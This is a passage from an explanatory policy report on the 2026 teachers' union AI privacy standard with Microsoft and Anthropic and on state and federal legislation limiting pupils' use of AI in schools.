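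Microsoft's agreement is with the Academy alone, and Weingarten signed it for the Academy. School districts, parents and teachers are not parties, and neither is the UFT, although Mulgrew helped announce the deal.

If a district asks for the protections, the company must write them into the district's existing agreement, either in the same words or in others that protect pupils at least as well. Until the company does so, the district has no rights under the Standard.

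Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate*, reported instead that Smith said the protections would take effect for every district on 1 November, whether or not the district did anything. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, is closer to the contract. It states that from that date districts "can add them" to an agreement without renegotiating or renewing it, so each district still has to add the protections itself.

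Once a district's agreement includes the protections, the district can cancel the agreement if Microsoft fails to fix a serious breach. It can also seek damages, but only those available under the agreement or the law. If the agreement already caps what Microsoft would pay, that cap probably still applies.

The Academy can enforce the Standard too, though slowly. It has to consult Microsoft and allow time for repairs, and it cannot remove the company just for unfinished repairs while Microsoft is working on them diligently. After that, the Academy or the AFT can remove Microsoft from the Standard and announce the removal, usually after giving the company five business days to comment. In an emergency, either of them, or a district, can go straight to court for an order to stop the harm.

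The Standard gives parents no right to sue. A parent who learns that a company has misused a child's essays would have to persuade the district to act or rely on any other laws that apply.

Microsoft also agreed to defend the Academy and the AFT if a district or user sues them over a covered product, and to pay any damages. This protects the union from liability for endorsing Microsoft's products, but it does not protect schools.

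The agreement lasts two years and continues only if both sides renew it in writing. Microsoft can leave sooner on 60 days' notice without giving a reason. A district that has already put the protections into its own agreement would presumably keep them until that agreement ended, so districts have good reason to ask for them early.

### Does Anthropic's version apply automatically?

The AFT says the Standard covers Anthropic's existing agreements with districts. *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026), which drew on the union's press release, reported that it "automatically applies" to those agreements where districts use Claude for Teachers. Modan also reported that the terms would apply to existing agreements. On the day of the announcement, the AFT (2026) said the deal made the protections enforceable in "thousands" of schools.

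However, the signed copies of the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) have the same wording for Anthropic and Microsoft on this point. Each company must make the protections available "upon request", and its duties cover customers who have "opted in".

Anthropic's own documents do not prove the union right either. Its *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (August 2026), which sets terms for public schools, does not mention the Standard. It requires written agreement from both sides to change a district's rights during its current term. When Anthropic updated its Claude for Teachers announcement on 13 November, three days after the deal, it extended the free offer to July 2028 but still described itself as "working with" the AFT on the standards.

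The union may be right in practice. Anthropic could have promised separately to treat every district as if it had opted in, and no district is likely to object to extra protection. But a district that wants to enforce the terms should ask to have them in writing. It should also check how it could enforce them, because Anthropic's terms require disputes to go to arbitration, a private alternative to court, unless the district's state forbids it.

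Asking could change what counts as a security breach. Anthropic's standard data agreement defines one as a failure of Anthropic's own security that exposes or destroys personal data, while the Standard counts any unauthorised access. If a thief guessed a teacher's password and read her notes on pupils, that would be a breach under the Standard but might not be under Anthropic's agreement.

The Standard may not cover teachers who signed up on their own, because it applies to products that an "educational entity" has licensed. A district can accept Anthropic's terms for Claude for Teachers once for all its staff, or a teacher can accept them herself. If she does, she still has Anthropic's promise not to train on her conversations, but no district has an agreement for that account that it could add the Standard to.

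### Products and data outside the Standard

The Standard covers only generative AI products that are "primarily designed and marketed" for education and that schools use under an agreement with the company. It excludes general-purpose products for office work, communication, search and cloud computing, even if a school has paid for them.

This leaves a lot of uncertainty about which Microsoft products are covered, and neither the contract nor the fact sheet lists them. Learning Zone, which promises teachers a live view of what pupils are doing, is plainly for schools. The Copilot chatbot is for general use, but Education Week noted that Microsoft also has a version for K-12 schools. Microsoft could produce a list quickly, and a district should ask for one before it signs.

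Pupils mostly use Anthropic's models through other companies' software, such as MagicSchool. A school that buys MagicSchool has an agreement with MagicSchool, so Anthropic's contract does not cover what pupils type there. In practice, the contract mainly protects what teachers upload about their pupils.

Telemetry is also excluded. This is technical information about how a product runs, such as how long an answer took or which button crashed the program, after the company has removed anything that could reasonably identify a pupil or teacher. Microsoft may use it to make "product improvements", but not to train generative models, build profiles of pupils or sell advertising. The wording seems to allow training other kinds of model, such as one that predicts how many servers a school will need.

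That example is harmless, and no company could run software without some data of this kind. But a company could also learn from telemetry that pupils give up on an exercise after 30 seconds, and redesign it to hold their attention, which might not help them learn.

### One essay, two products

Suppose a ninth-grader writes a 600-word essay about her brother's arrest and pastes it into an AI writing coach that Microsoft designed for schools. Her district has added the Standard to its Microsoft agreement.

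Microsoft may not use the student's essay to train its models, even with the names taken out, or to sell advertising. It may log that someone submitted 600 words and waited four seconds for a reply, if nobody could reasonably trace the record to her. If she wrote about hurting herself, Microsoft may also analyse the passage and use it to improve its self-harm detector. The coach may suggest a grade, but her teacher must be able to review it. If the district deletes the essay, Microsoft has up to 180 days to erase it from its active systems.

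The next day she pastes the same essay into an AI assistant in an ordinary word processor, which Microsoft sells to both law firms and schools. The Standard does not protect her here. She may still have a good deal of protection, because privacy law applies and the district's ordinary contract may contain many of the same promises, but the district would have to read that contract to know whether it does. If she used a free chatbot at home on her own account, the district would have no contract with the company.

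Both products could be on the same laptop and use the same login. A ninth-grader won't know which one is "primarily designed" for education, and many teachers won't either.

### Fairplay's objection

Fairplay, which wants a five-year pause, welcomed the limits on collecting data and using it for training and advertising. But its director, Josh Golin, objected in *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026) that the agreement "elides the most important question of all", which is whether pupils should use AI products at school. He hoped the agreement would not fool schools into thinking the products were safe and effective, or persuade lawmakers that they no longer needed to act.

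Golin is right that the Standard does not address this. It even includes stricter settings for pupils under 13 and a way to record whether their parents have consented. The AFT can reasonably answer that it still wants its elementary ban and that children already using AI need protection in the meantime. Mulgrew said on the day of the announcement that he did not think AI was appropriate from kindergarten through eighth grade "at this point in time". He wanted trained teachers to examine the products before New York City considered lifting its moratorium.

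Golin also claimed there was "no evidence" that AI products teach children effectively. That goes too far, since a small randomised trial found a large benefit from an earlier version of Amira's reading tutor. But a product could meet the Standard without any such evidence, so a school should not treat a company's signature as a recommendation.

His practical complaint was that schools have to carry out and enforce the contract, which he thought they were not equipped to do. The details support him, because a district has to know the Standard exists, ask for it, work out which products it covers, collect consent for some young children, and take action against Microsoft if something goes wrong. New York City might manage that, but a district with three schools probably would not, and it could hardly afford a long dispute with Microsoft.

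Fairplay instead wanted industry-wide laws that state attorneys general and families could enforce. Weingarten said at a briefing on the deal that the union would also "keep fighting" for federal and state rules, according to Sparks. In the AFT's announcement, she argued that nobody else had stepped up.

### Can a company really make the data anonymous?

Privacy researchers have long doubted that removing names makes people anonymous. Sparks gave a hypothetical example. A teacher uploads notes about a reading method she uses with pupils who have a certain kind of dyslexia. One pupil's essay, about a family fight on holiday in Maine, shows signs of the same condition. Another teacher asks an AI tool for help with a kind letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip to Maine. Together, the notes, the essay and the request might identify the child and reveal the disability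 and the divorce.

Sparks reported that recent studies have found AI models can often make connections like this, though none of the studies has used data from pupils. The risk is plausible, but her example doesn't fit the telemetry rule well. Essays and letters are not technical data about how a product runs, and the Standard bars training on them even after the company has removed the names. The risk would be greater if Microsoft read "telemetry" broadly enough to include pieces of pupils' writing.

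On paper, the definition covers that too, because it excludes data that could reasonably identify a pupil from telemetry. But Microsoft decides which data that is, on its own computers, and a district would be unlikely to notice a mistake. The Academy could ask for Microsoft's yearly statement on training, but that statement does not have to cover whether the telemetry is anonymous.

### The charge of a pact with a funder

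The harshest attack came from the left. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) pointed out that the Academy had signed an agreement with a company that funds it. Its reporter, Renae Cassimeda, objected that no educators in the union had voted on the deal or been consulted, and that the union had agreed to police its own members for Microsoft. Her other objection, which has no bearing on the contract's merits, was that Weingarten had presented the Standard in Washington on 15 September at an event where Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, appeared along with Senator Bernie Sanders.

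Cassimeda is right that districts get the protections only on request, that the agreement expires in two years, and that it doesn't cover general-purpose products. Her claim that it excludes Copilot and Teams is less certain, because the agreement names neither and Microsoft has a schools version of Copilot. She is also right that the ban on automated discipline and placement requires the Academy to teach the rule but doesn't require Microsoft to build anything. However, the Academy promised only to instruct teachers, not to check whether they comply, and Microsoft did accept the general rule about human review.

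The conflict of interest is more serious than the wording. If Microsoft breaks the Standard, the Academy has to decide whether to expel its largest corporate funder. Cassimeda noted that the AFT is also a partner in Microsoft Elevate, a $4 billion programme through which the company donates software to schools and trains teachers to use Copilot. Microsoft wants more schools to feel comfortable buying AI, and a union's approval helps with that.

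The AFT does not seem to have answered the article directly. It has said more generally that it approached the companies first and won a "hard-fought" agreement with "real teeth". "Anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list," Weingarten said. The strongest point in the union's favour is that districts can enforce the terms without the Academy's permission, whatever Microsoft pays the Academy. But few districts have experience of disputes with a company that size, so the Academy's willingness to act still matters. The Academy could ease the worry by having people whose salaries do not depend on the companies make decisions about breaches.

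### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI, which also funds the Academy, does not seem to have signed by early December. When Microsoft's deal became public, Weingarten said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had "expressed willingness" and that she hoped they would sign soon. Anthropic signed two months later. OpenAI did not reply to Gioino's questions in September, and it is hard to find a later public statement from the company on whether it will sign.

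The Standard uses one of OpenAI's services as its example of a product that stores no prompts or answers, and its list of parties has seven blank spaces for more companies, so OpenAI was apparently expected to sign. OpenAI has had a version of ChatGPT for teachers since November 2025, which the Standard could cover. Read strictly, the contract might even stop OpenAI from serving the Academy until OpenAI meets the terms, although its contribution to the Academy includes technical resources. There is no sign that the Academy has applied the rule that way.

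Google does not fund the Academy and does not seem to have taken a public position on the Standard. It arguably matters more than OpenAI because so many schools use its accounts and it offers a version of its Gemini chatbot for schools. Weingarten wants the terms to become "an industry standard", which is hard to imagine without Google. But even if Google had signed, the Standard would not have helped Los Angeles and Chicago in their dispute over AI summaries in November, because it excludes general-purpose search.

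## What state and federal lawmakers did, May to December 2026

By early December, no state legislature seems to have enacted the AFT's elementary ban. A state law could have made the ban binding on every district in the state, which no union contract can do. States passed many laws on classroom technology in 2026, but most were about screens, and most passed before Weingarten spoke.

She spoke at a bad time of year for changing state law. Many legislatures do most of their work between January and early summer, and Missouri's had adjourned on 15 May. In most states, her plan could not shape a bill from the start until 2027.

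### The laws that came first

Lawmakers had already proposed more than 50 bills on AI in education in 21 states in 2025, according to Langreo's *States Put ‘Unprecedented’ Attention on AI’s Role in Schools* (2026). In 2026 they filed more than 134 in 31 states, according to Stateline's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*. OPB's *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* (2026) reported that Alabama, Tennessee, Utah and Virginia had passed laws on classroom technology by 1 May.

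Nobody agrees on how many states passed laws on school devices and digital tools in 2026. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, gave Education Week's count of seven without naming them. Stateline's *States move to limit classroom screen time* (2026) counted four, Whiteboard Advisors' *Screen time legislation is moving fast* (2026) counted six, and Roche (2026), in *Burbio School Tracker 6/23*, counted eleven. The totals depend on whether a study or a lesson about phone addiction counts as a restriction. These are the six states on Whiteboard Advisors' list, with what each did about AI:

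| State | Screens and devices | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Model policy with rules for each group of grades | Educators must authorise pupils' use, with no minimum age |
| Iowa | At most 60 minutes of digital instruction a day through fifth grade | No known rule |
| Tennessee | Districts must limit device use through fifth grade | No known rule |
| Alabama | Screen-time standards up to kindergarten, from January 2027 | A separate law requires a course that includes AI for graduation |
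| Virginia | Lessons on the addictive potential of devices | A separate law pays for AI pilots |
| Maine | A study of classroom technology | The study covers schools' policies on generative AI |

Some states already had laws similar to the AFT's screen rule when Weingarten proposed it, but none had a law like her elementary AI rule. Two of the states that acted on screens were also promoting AI.

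### Utah

Utah's law went further than the others. The governor signed it on 18 March, ten weeks before the speech, after 68 House members voted for it, according to FastDemocracy's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026). The Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) required the state board of education to post a model policy before 1 December. Each district has until July 2027 to adopt that policy or write its own with a similar structure. If a district does neither, the state's model applies.

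The text is looser than the ban on classroom screen time from kindergarten through third grade that most summaries describe, because it defines "screen-time" as time on a device that does not involve "instruction, guidance, or interaction with" a teacher or other school staff. A second-grader could not read to an AI tutor on her own, but she could do so while a teacher guided her. In grades 4 to 6 of an elementary school, pupils may use devices under direct supervision for a defined academic purpose. The AFT would bar the tutor in all these cases.

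The AI rules have no age limit. The model policy must encourage teachers to use AI and to reduce their workload with it. Pupils may not do schoolwork with generative AI unless an educator authorises it for a specific purpose, and schools must tell parents in writing when a class uses it. High schools can offer a supervised "sandbox" course on AI, but they need a parent's written consent.

Utah's law stops teachers from letting generative AI grade work "independently", so a teacher could presumably review a chatbot's suggested grade and accept it. Education Week described the law more broadly in April, reporting that it barred schools from using AI to grade work. On 5 June a committee of the state board added a ban on automatic grading to the rule implementing the law, according to *Standards committee forwards classroom-technology rule, adds ban on AI auto-grading* (2026), Citizen Portal's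 AI-written summary of the meeting.

The most demanding part of the law has received less attention. Before a school uses any digital tool, the district must ensure that someone has "demonstrated" its "significant educational value" and that it helps pupils learn. This requires proof of benefit before use, as Horvath wanted. But the legislature appropriated no money for the law, and a later clause accepts "evidence, data, or demonstrated educational value", which a seller's own study might satisfy. How much the requirement matters will depend on how the state board decides to measure whether tools meet it.

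A second Utah law, S.B. 88, lets parents see which websites their children visit on school devices and for how long. Christine Cooke Fairbanks of the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank that supported the law, called it a "common-sense addition".

### How strict bills became mild ones

Virginia's AI law began as House Bill 1186, which *State AI Bills to Watch in 2026* (Hensley, 2026) described in January as a measure to stop pupils of any age from using a chatbot for lessons or assignments. The enacted version instead sets up a programme to fund, evaluate and expand new uses of AI in schools, according to FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026).

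Legislators scaled back other bills too. The first draft of Tennessee's bill would have barred digital tools from elementary schools, but lawmakers in both parties questioned whether schools could manage that. Missouri's bill originally would have capped digital instruction at 45 minutes a day and required 70% of pupils' work to be on paper, along with lessons in cursive. After educators objected, legislators reduced it to a requirement that districts write their own policies. The House passed it 143–10, but it ran out of time in the Senate.

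In Vermont, two Democrats wanted companies to meet state standards before schools could use their products. The state's education agency said it did not have the capacity to write such standards, so lawmakers amended the bill to require a public register of products and a report on how standards might work. New York City, by contrast, promised to review whether products help children learn before it had anyone to do the reviews.

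By 10 June, FutureEd had counted 71 state bills on AI in teaching, 11 of which had become law. Several of the laws leave the details to districts. Oklahoma's May law requires each district to have a written AI policy before the 2027–28 school year. Teachers there must review anything AI produces before using it in class, and parents can opt their children out of student-facing AI without academic penalty. Idaho's law prohibits replacing teachers with AI, and Maryland's gives every school system an AI coordinator.

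An elementary AI ban with no exceptions would probably fare like the bills in Tennessee and Missouri. Whiteboard Advisors noticed that several of the stricter laws that passed explicitly exempted technology for disabled pupils.

### New York's Assembly Bill A9190

On 3 November 2025, almost seven months before the speech, Robert Carroll, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, introduced the bill that most resembles the AFT's demand. *An Act to amend the education law* (2025) would keep AI out of classrooms before ninth grade, making it stricter than the AFT's plan, whose ban covers only elementary school.

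Carroll told Stateline that he uses AI in his own work and sees its value. He struggled with dyslexia as a child and thinks technology can help pupils with disabilities. But he worries that AI could undermine the basic skills, especially reading and arithmetic, that children need before they can use it well. This is the cognitive offloading argument, which is stronger for a six-year-old than for an eighth grader.

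The bill's definition of AI is too broad because it includes any machine-based system that "makes decisions based on algorithms". That covers ChatGPT and Amira, but it also seems to cover spellcheckers, search engines and maths programs that choose the next problem based on a child's last answer. Read literally, it would also cover the web filters schools use to block ChatGPT. New York City avoided most of this problem by restricting only generative AI.

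The main exception is also badly worded. Schools could use AI for "diagnostic purposes or explicit instruction interventions for students with disabilities". If "for students with disabilities" applies to the whole phrase, a school could not use AI to screen a whole class for dyslexia, because most of those children have no diagnosis yet. If it applies only to the interventions, the school could. The bill has no exception for pupils who are learning English, so they would lose AI translation.

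Staff could still use AI for "administrative and planning purposes". But the ban covers classroom AI no matter who uses it, so a teacher who planned a lesson with a chatbot might not be allowed to show the chatbot to her seventh-graders. The text includes no penalty. It also refers to "schools" without specifying public ones, so it may be unclear whether the ban covers private schools such as Alpha's campus in Manhattan.

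Hensley, policy director at the Learning Agency, an education consultancy, called the bill an overreach because it would remove even safe products with a record of improving learning. Few products for young children have much of a record. Her objection applies better to the middle-school grades, where trials have at least shown small gains from ordinary maths software that the bill's definition might also cover.

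She also thought in January that the bill lacked the support to pass, since it had no cosponsors. On 30 April, Senator Jackson introduced an identical bill in the New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the education law* (2026). In June the Assembly's version was still in committee, according to LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A09190* (2025). If it does not pass by the end of December, it lapses with the two-year session, and Carroll would have to reintroduce it.

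He would have a good reason to reintroduce the bill. It would take effect on the first 1 July after becoming law, so if the state enacted it in spring 2027, it could replace New York City's one-year moratorium just as that expired. He could also adopt the city's narrower definition and its exceptions.

### Bills and rules after the speech

The toughest new bill in New York came from Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator from Brooklyn. Gould (2026) reported on 21 August in *Make classrooms analog again?* that the bill would require largely pencil-and-paper teaching through fifth grade. Middle schools could use a computer lab or a shared cart of laptops, and high-school students could have their own computer only if a parent agreed. The bill would also ban chatbots and generative AI, apparently in every grade, which would end New York City's high-school pilots. It exempts pupils with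 disabilities who need devices to learn.

Gounardes, whose eldest child was about to start kindergarten, spoke of his own worries and those of other parents. He introduced the bill long after the regular session had ended, so it too will probably have to start again in 2027.

Other New York bills were more likely a response to a school district's robot pilot than to Weingarten. In early July the Salamanca school district announced the pilot, with a company called Realbotix, for its high-school science and arts programme, but it had put the plan on hold by the end of the month, The Post-Journal (2026) reported. On 29 July three senators introduced another *An Act to amend the education law* (New York State Senate, 2026), this one on humanoid robots and AI avatars in teaching. Another lawmaker, Tapia, wrote in support of her own bill that the state needed guardrails so that technology would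 not replace "the essential role of teachers", a view Weingarten would surely share.

Earlier in 2026, Florida's Senate had voted 37–1 for an "AI Bill of Rights" that would have limited pupils' access to AI teaching tools before sixth grade, but the bill died in the House. It was the closest any state came to a rule like the AFT's, although it made exceptions for translation for English learners, help for disabled pupils, and use supervised by an adult.

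Governor Ron DeSantis had backed the bill, and in August his administration turned to regulation. Waagmeester (2026), in *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from pre-K to Ph.D*, described state bodies working together on policies for every level of public education. In September the state's Board of Education approved a rule requiring parents to opt in before a public or charter school pupil uses an AI teaching tool directly (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*).

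Florida's rule seems to be the strongest statewide limit on student-facing AI since the speech, but it relies on parental consent rather than the ban the union proposed. Students can use a tool such as the reading tutor only if a parent returns a consent form. Weingarten feared that letting families choose would divide classes between students who use AI and students who don't, and Florida's teachers will soon find out whether she was right.

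A South Carolina bill would also require parents' written consent and, unlike the AFT's contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic, would let parents sue. In June, a North Carolina bill to require lessons about AI and set ethical limits on its use had support from both parties (Taylor and Denning, 2026, *Putting guardrails on AI in education. Bipartisan support for NC legislation*). The bill would not keep young children away from AI.

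These are the main state measures that would limit pupils' own use of AI, with their latest known status:

| Measure | Limit on pupils | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Utah H.B. 273 | An educator must authorise generative AI | Law since March |
| Oklahoma S.B. 1734 | Parents can opt out | Law since May |
| Florida "AI Bill of Rights" | Limited before sixth grade, with exceptions | Died in the House |
| Florida education board rule | Parents must opt in | Approved in September |
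| New York A9190 and S10133 | No AI in classrooms before ninth grade, with exceptions | A9190 in committee in June |
| Gounardes's bill, New York | No chatbots or generative AI | Introduced in August |
| South Carolina H.B. 5253 | Parents must opt in | Proposed, as of June |

In *US states set new limits on AI use in classrooms*, Miller (2026) found little formal industry opposition to the new state AI laws. Companies had been more willing to fight limits on screen time. The Software and Information Industry Association called Oklahoma's proposed one-hour screen cap an "unfunded mandate", and the cap failed. The difference makes sense, because companies can still sell as much software in a state that requires teachers to check its output.

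Justin Reich, who studies digital media at MIT, told Stateline that states should admit how little they know. He said that if someone checked the AI guides and moratoriums for evidence, many items would go in the "we're making this up" column. He is right, and his criticism applies as much to laws that encourage AI as to those that restrict it. Neither Carroll's bill nor the AFT's plan has an end date, but Reich's advice to expect revisions within two years is a good argument for putting one in any ban.

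### The federal government

President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 to bring AI into teaching throughout K-12, and the Education Department made AI a priority for its grants. In March 2026 Melania Trump appeared at the White House with a humanoid robot and described a future robot teacher called Plato, which would be "always patient, always available", though no company has built one.

The health department was meanwhile trying to reduce children's screen time. In May the Surgeon General's office recommended that schools limit screen time to improve pupils' focus, learning and health. Its advisory also proposed banning phones for the whole school day, as McDowell News reported. On 1 September the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called for "more real life" at an event on the harms of screen time. The Federal Communications Commission was also reviewing E-Rate, the programme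 that helps pay for schools' internet connections, and might limit or end it.

Kirsten Baesler, the assistant education secretary for elementary and secondary schools, took a position between the two, urging schools to consider a tool's "educational value" as well as the time pupils spend on it. Ed-tech trade bodies had argued much the same since the spring. Her advice is sensible, but very few trials have tested whether AI tutors have educational value in second grade.

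A school could follow all three by training its teachers to use AI, keeping young children off devices, and testing any software it still uses. This is close to the AFT's plan. Plato would not fit, because a robot that teaches children is clearly student-facing AI.

Trump had joined the industry in pushing to stop states from regulating AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. If he succeeds, federal policy could matter more. Whether school rules would be affected depends on the wording of the federal measure. A state is in a stronger position when it decides what its own schools may use than when it tells a company how to build a chatbot.

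Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, proposed the Safeguard Kids Act in July. Arcand (2026), in *Proposal Aims to Prevent Children From Using AI As a Therapist*, said it aimed to stop children from using AI for therapy and to promote safe AI education. West Orlando News' *Florida Senator Introduced Legislation to Protect Children at School* (2026) reported that by August Scott had introduced legislation on AI risks at school. The aim of keeping children from using AI for therapy overlaps with the AFT's demand for a ban on companion chatbots, since children confiding in chatbots about their troubles was one of the union's main worries.

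Scott's bill is not a response to the union, though. Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Greg Casar also acted independently of the union in proposing taxes that resemble its "tech tax". Casar and Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and Sanders proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. None of these measures would remove chatbots from elementary classrooms.

### Why the issue divides both parties

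Klein pointed out that Mamdani, a democratic socialist, agreed with Utah's heavily Republican legislature. Their reasons differ. Mamdani talks about companies that profit from children's data, while many Republican lawmakers want to give parents more control over school devices and bring back paper and, in Missouri, handwriting.

The opponents also come from both parties. Trump promotes AI in class, and his wife invited a ten-year-old from Alpha School to the State of the Union address, although Senator Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blames school devices for worse mental health and lower scores. The Biden administration had also encouraged schools to explore AI, and Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, argued in January that technology can be "a force for good" for children if it has strong guardrails.

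Teachers' unions have not consistently sided with Democrats on this either. Iowa's NEA affiliate backed the one-hour cap sponsored by Samantha Fett, a Republican and founding member of her county's chapter of Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group. In Kansas, the NEA affiliate joined school districts and the state's parent-teacher association in opposing a similar bill from a Republican senator, Scott Hill. One superintendent there said the bill trampled on local control, a complaint usually made by conservatives.

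Hill, who describes himself as "very conservative", told Education Week that Horvath's book had deeply influenced him. Lawmakers behind the Vermont and Tennessee bills, a Democrat and a Republican, also cited Horvath. These bills all came before 27 May. State legislators had already been having this argument for months when Weingarten quoted Horvath at the Press Club, and her screen rule resembles theirs more because of his influence than hers.

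Republicans who agree with the union about screens would still struggle to support its whole plan, because point 9 opposes losing public money to private-school vouchers and point 10 proposes a new tax. A legislator could copy the first two points and drop the rest, which would give the union its ban but none of the money. Republican-led states also tend to offer parents a choice where the union wants a single rule, as with Florida's permission form and Utah parents' right to inspect their child's browsing.

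Some experts who dislike ed tech doubt that legislation is the right tool. Meg Leta Jones, who liked much of the AFT's speech, told Education Week in April that state laws can be "really heavy-handed". Catharyn Shelton of Northern Arizona University disagreed, saying schools lack the staff and time to cut back unless a law makes them. Events that autumn partly supported both views. New York City and Los Angeles restricted AI without a new state law, but most districts did not restrict it nearly as much.

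### Weingarten's lobbying in the autumn

By September, Weingarten was asking for AI laws that reached well beyond the classroom. On 15 September she appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which also featured Sanders and Steve Bannon. Five days later, her column *AI safety must be the priority* (American Federation of Teachers, 2026) called on officials to make safety as important as innovation.

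Sharing an event with Bannon was reasonable politics, though it drew criticism from the left. Limits on classroom technology won large majorities with Republican support in Utah, Missouri and the Florida Senate, and she will need that support in most states.

The broader message may be less useful for the elementary ban, because state legislators can do little about superintelligence but can decide whether third-graders use chatbots at school. To get such a bill, the union would have to write one that defines "elementary", lists the exceptions and sets a start date. The May plan did none of these. Hill intends to bring his Kansas bill back in 2027 if he wins another term, and Whiteboard Advisors expects Missouri to try again.
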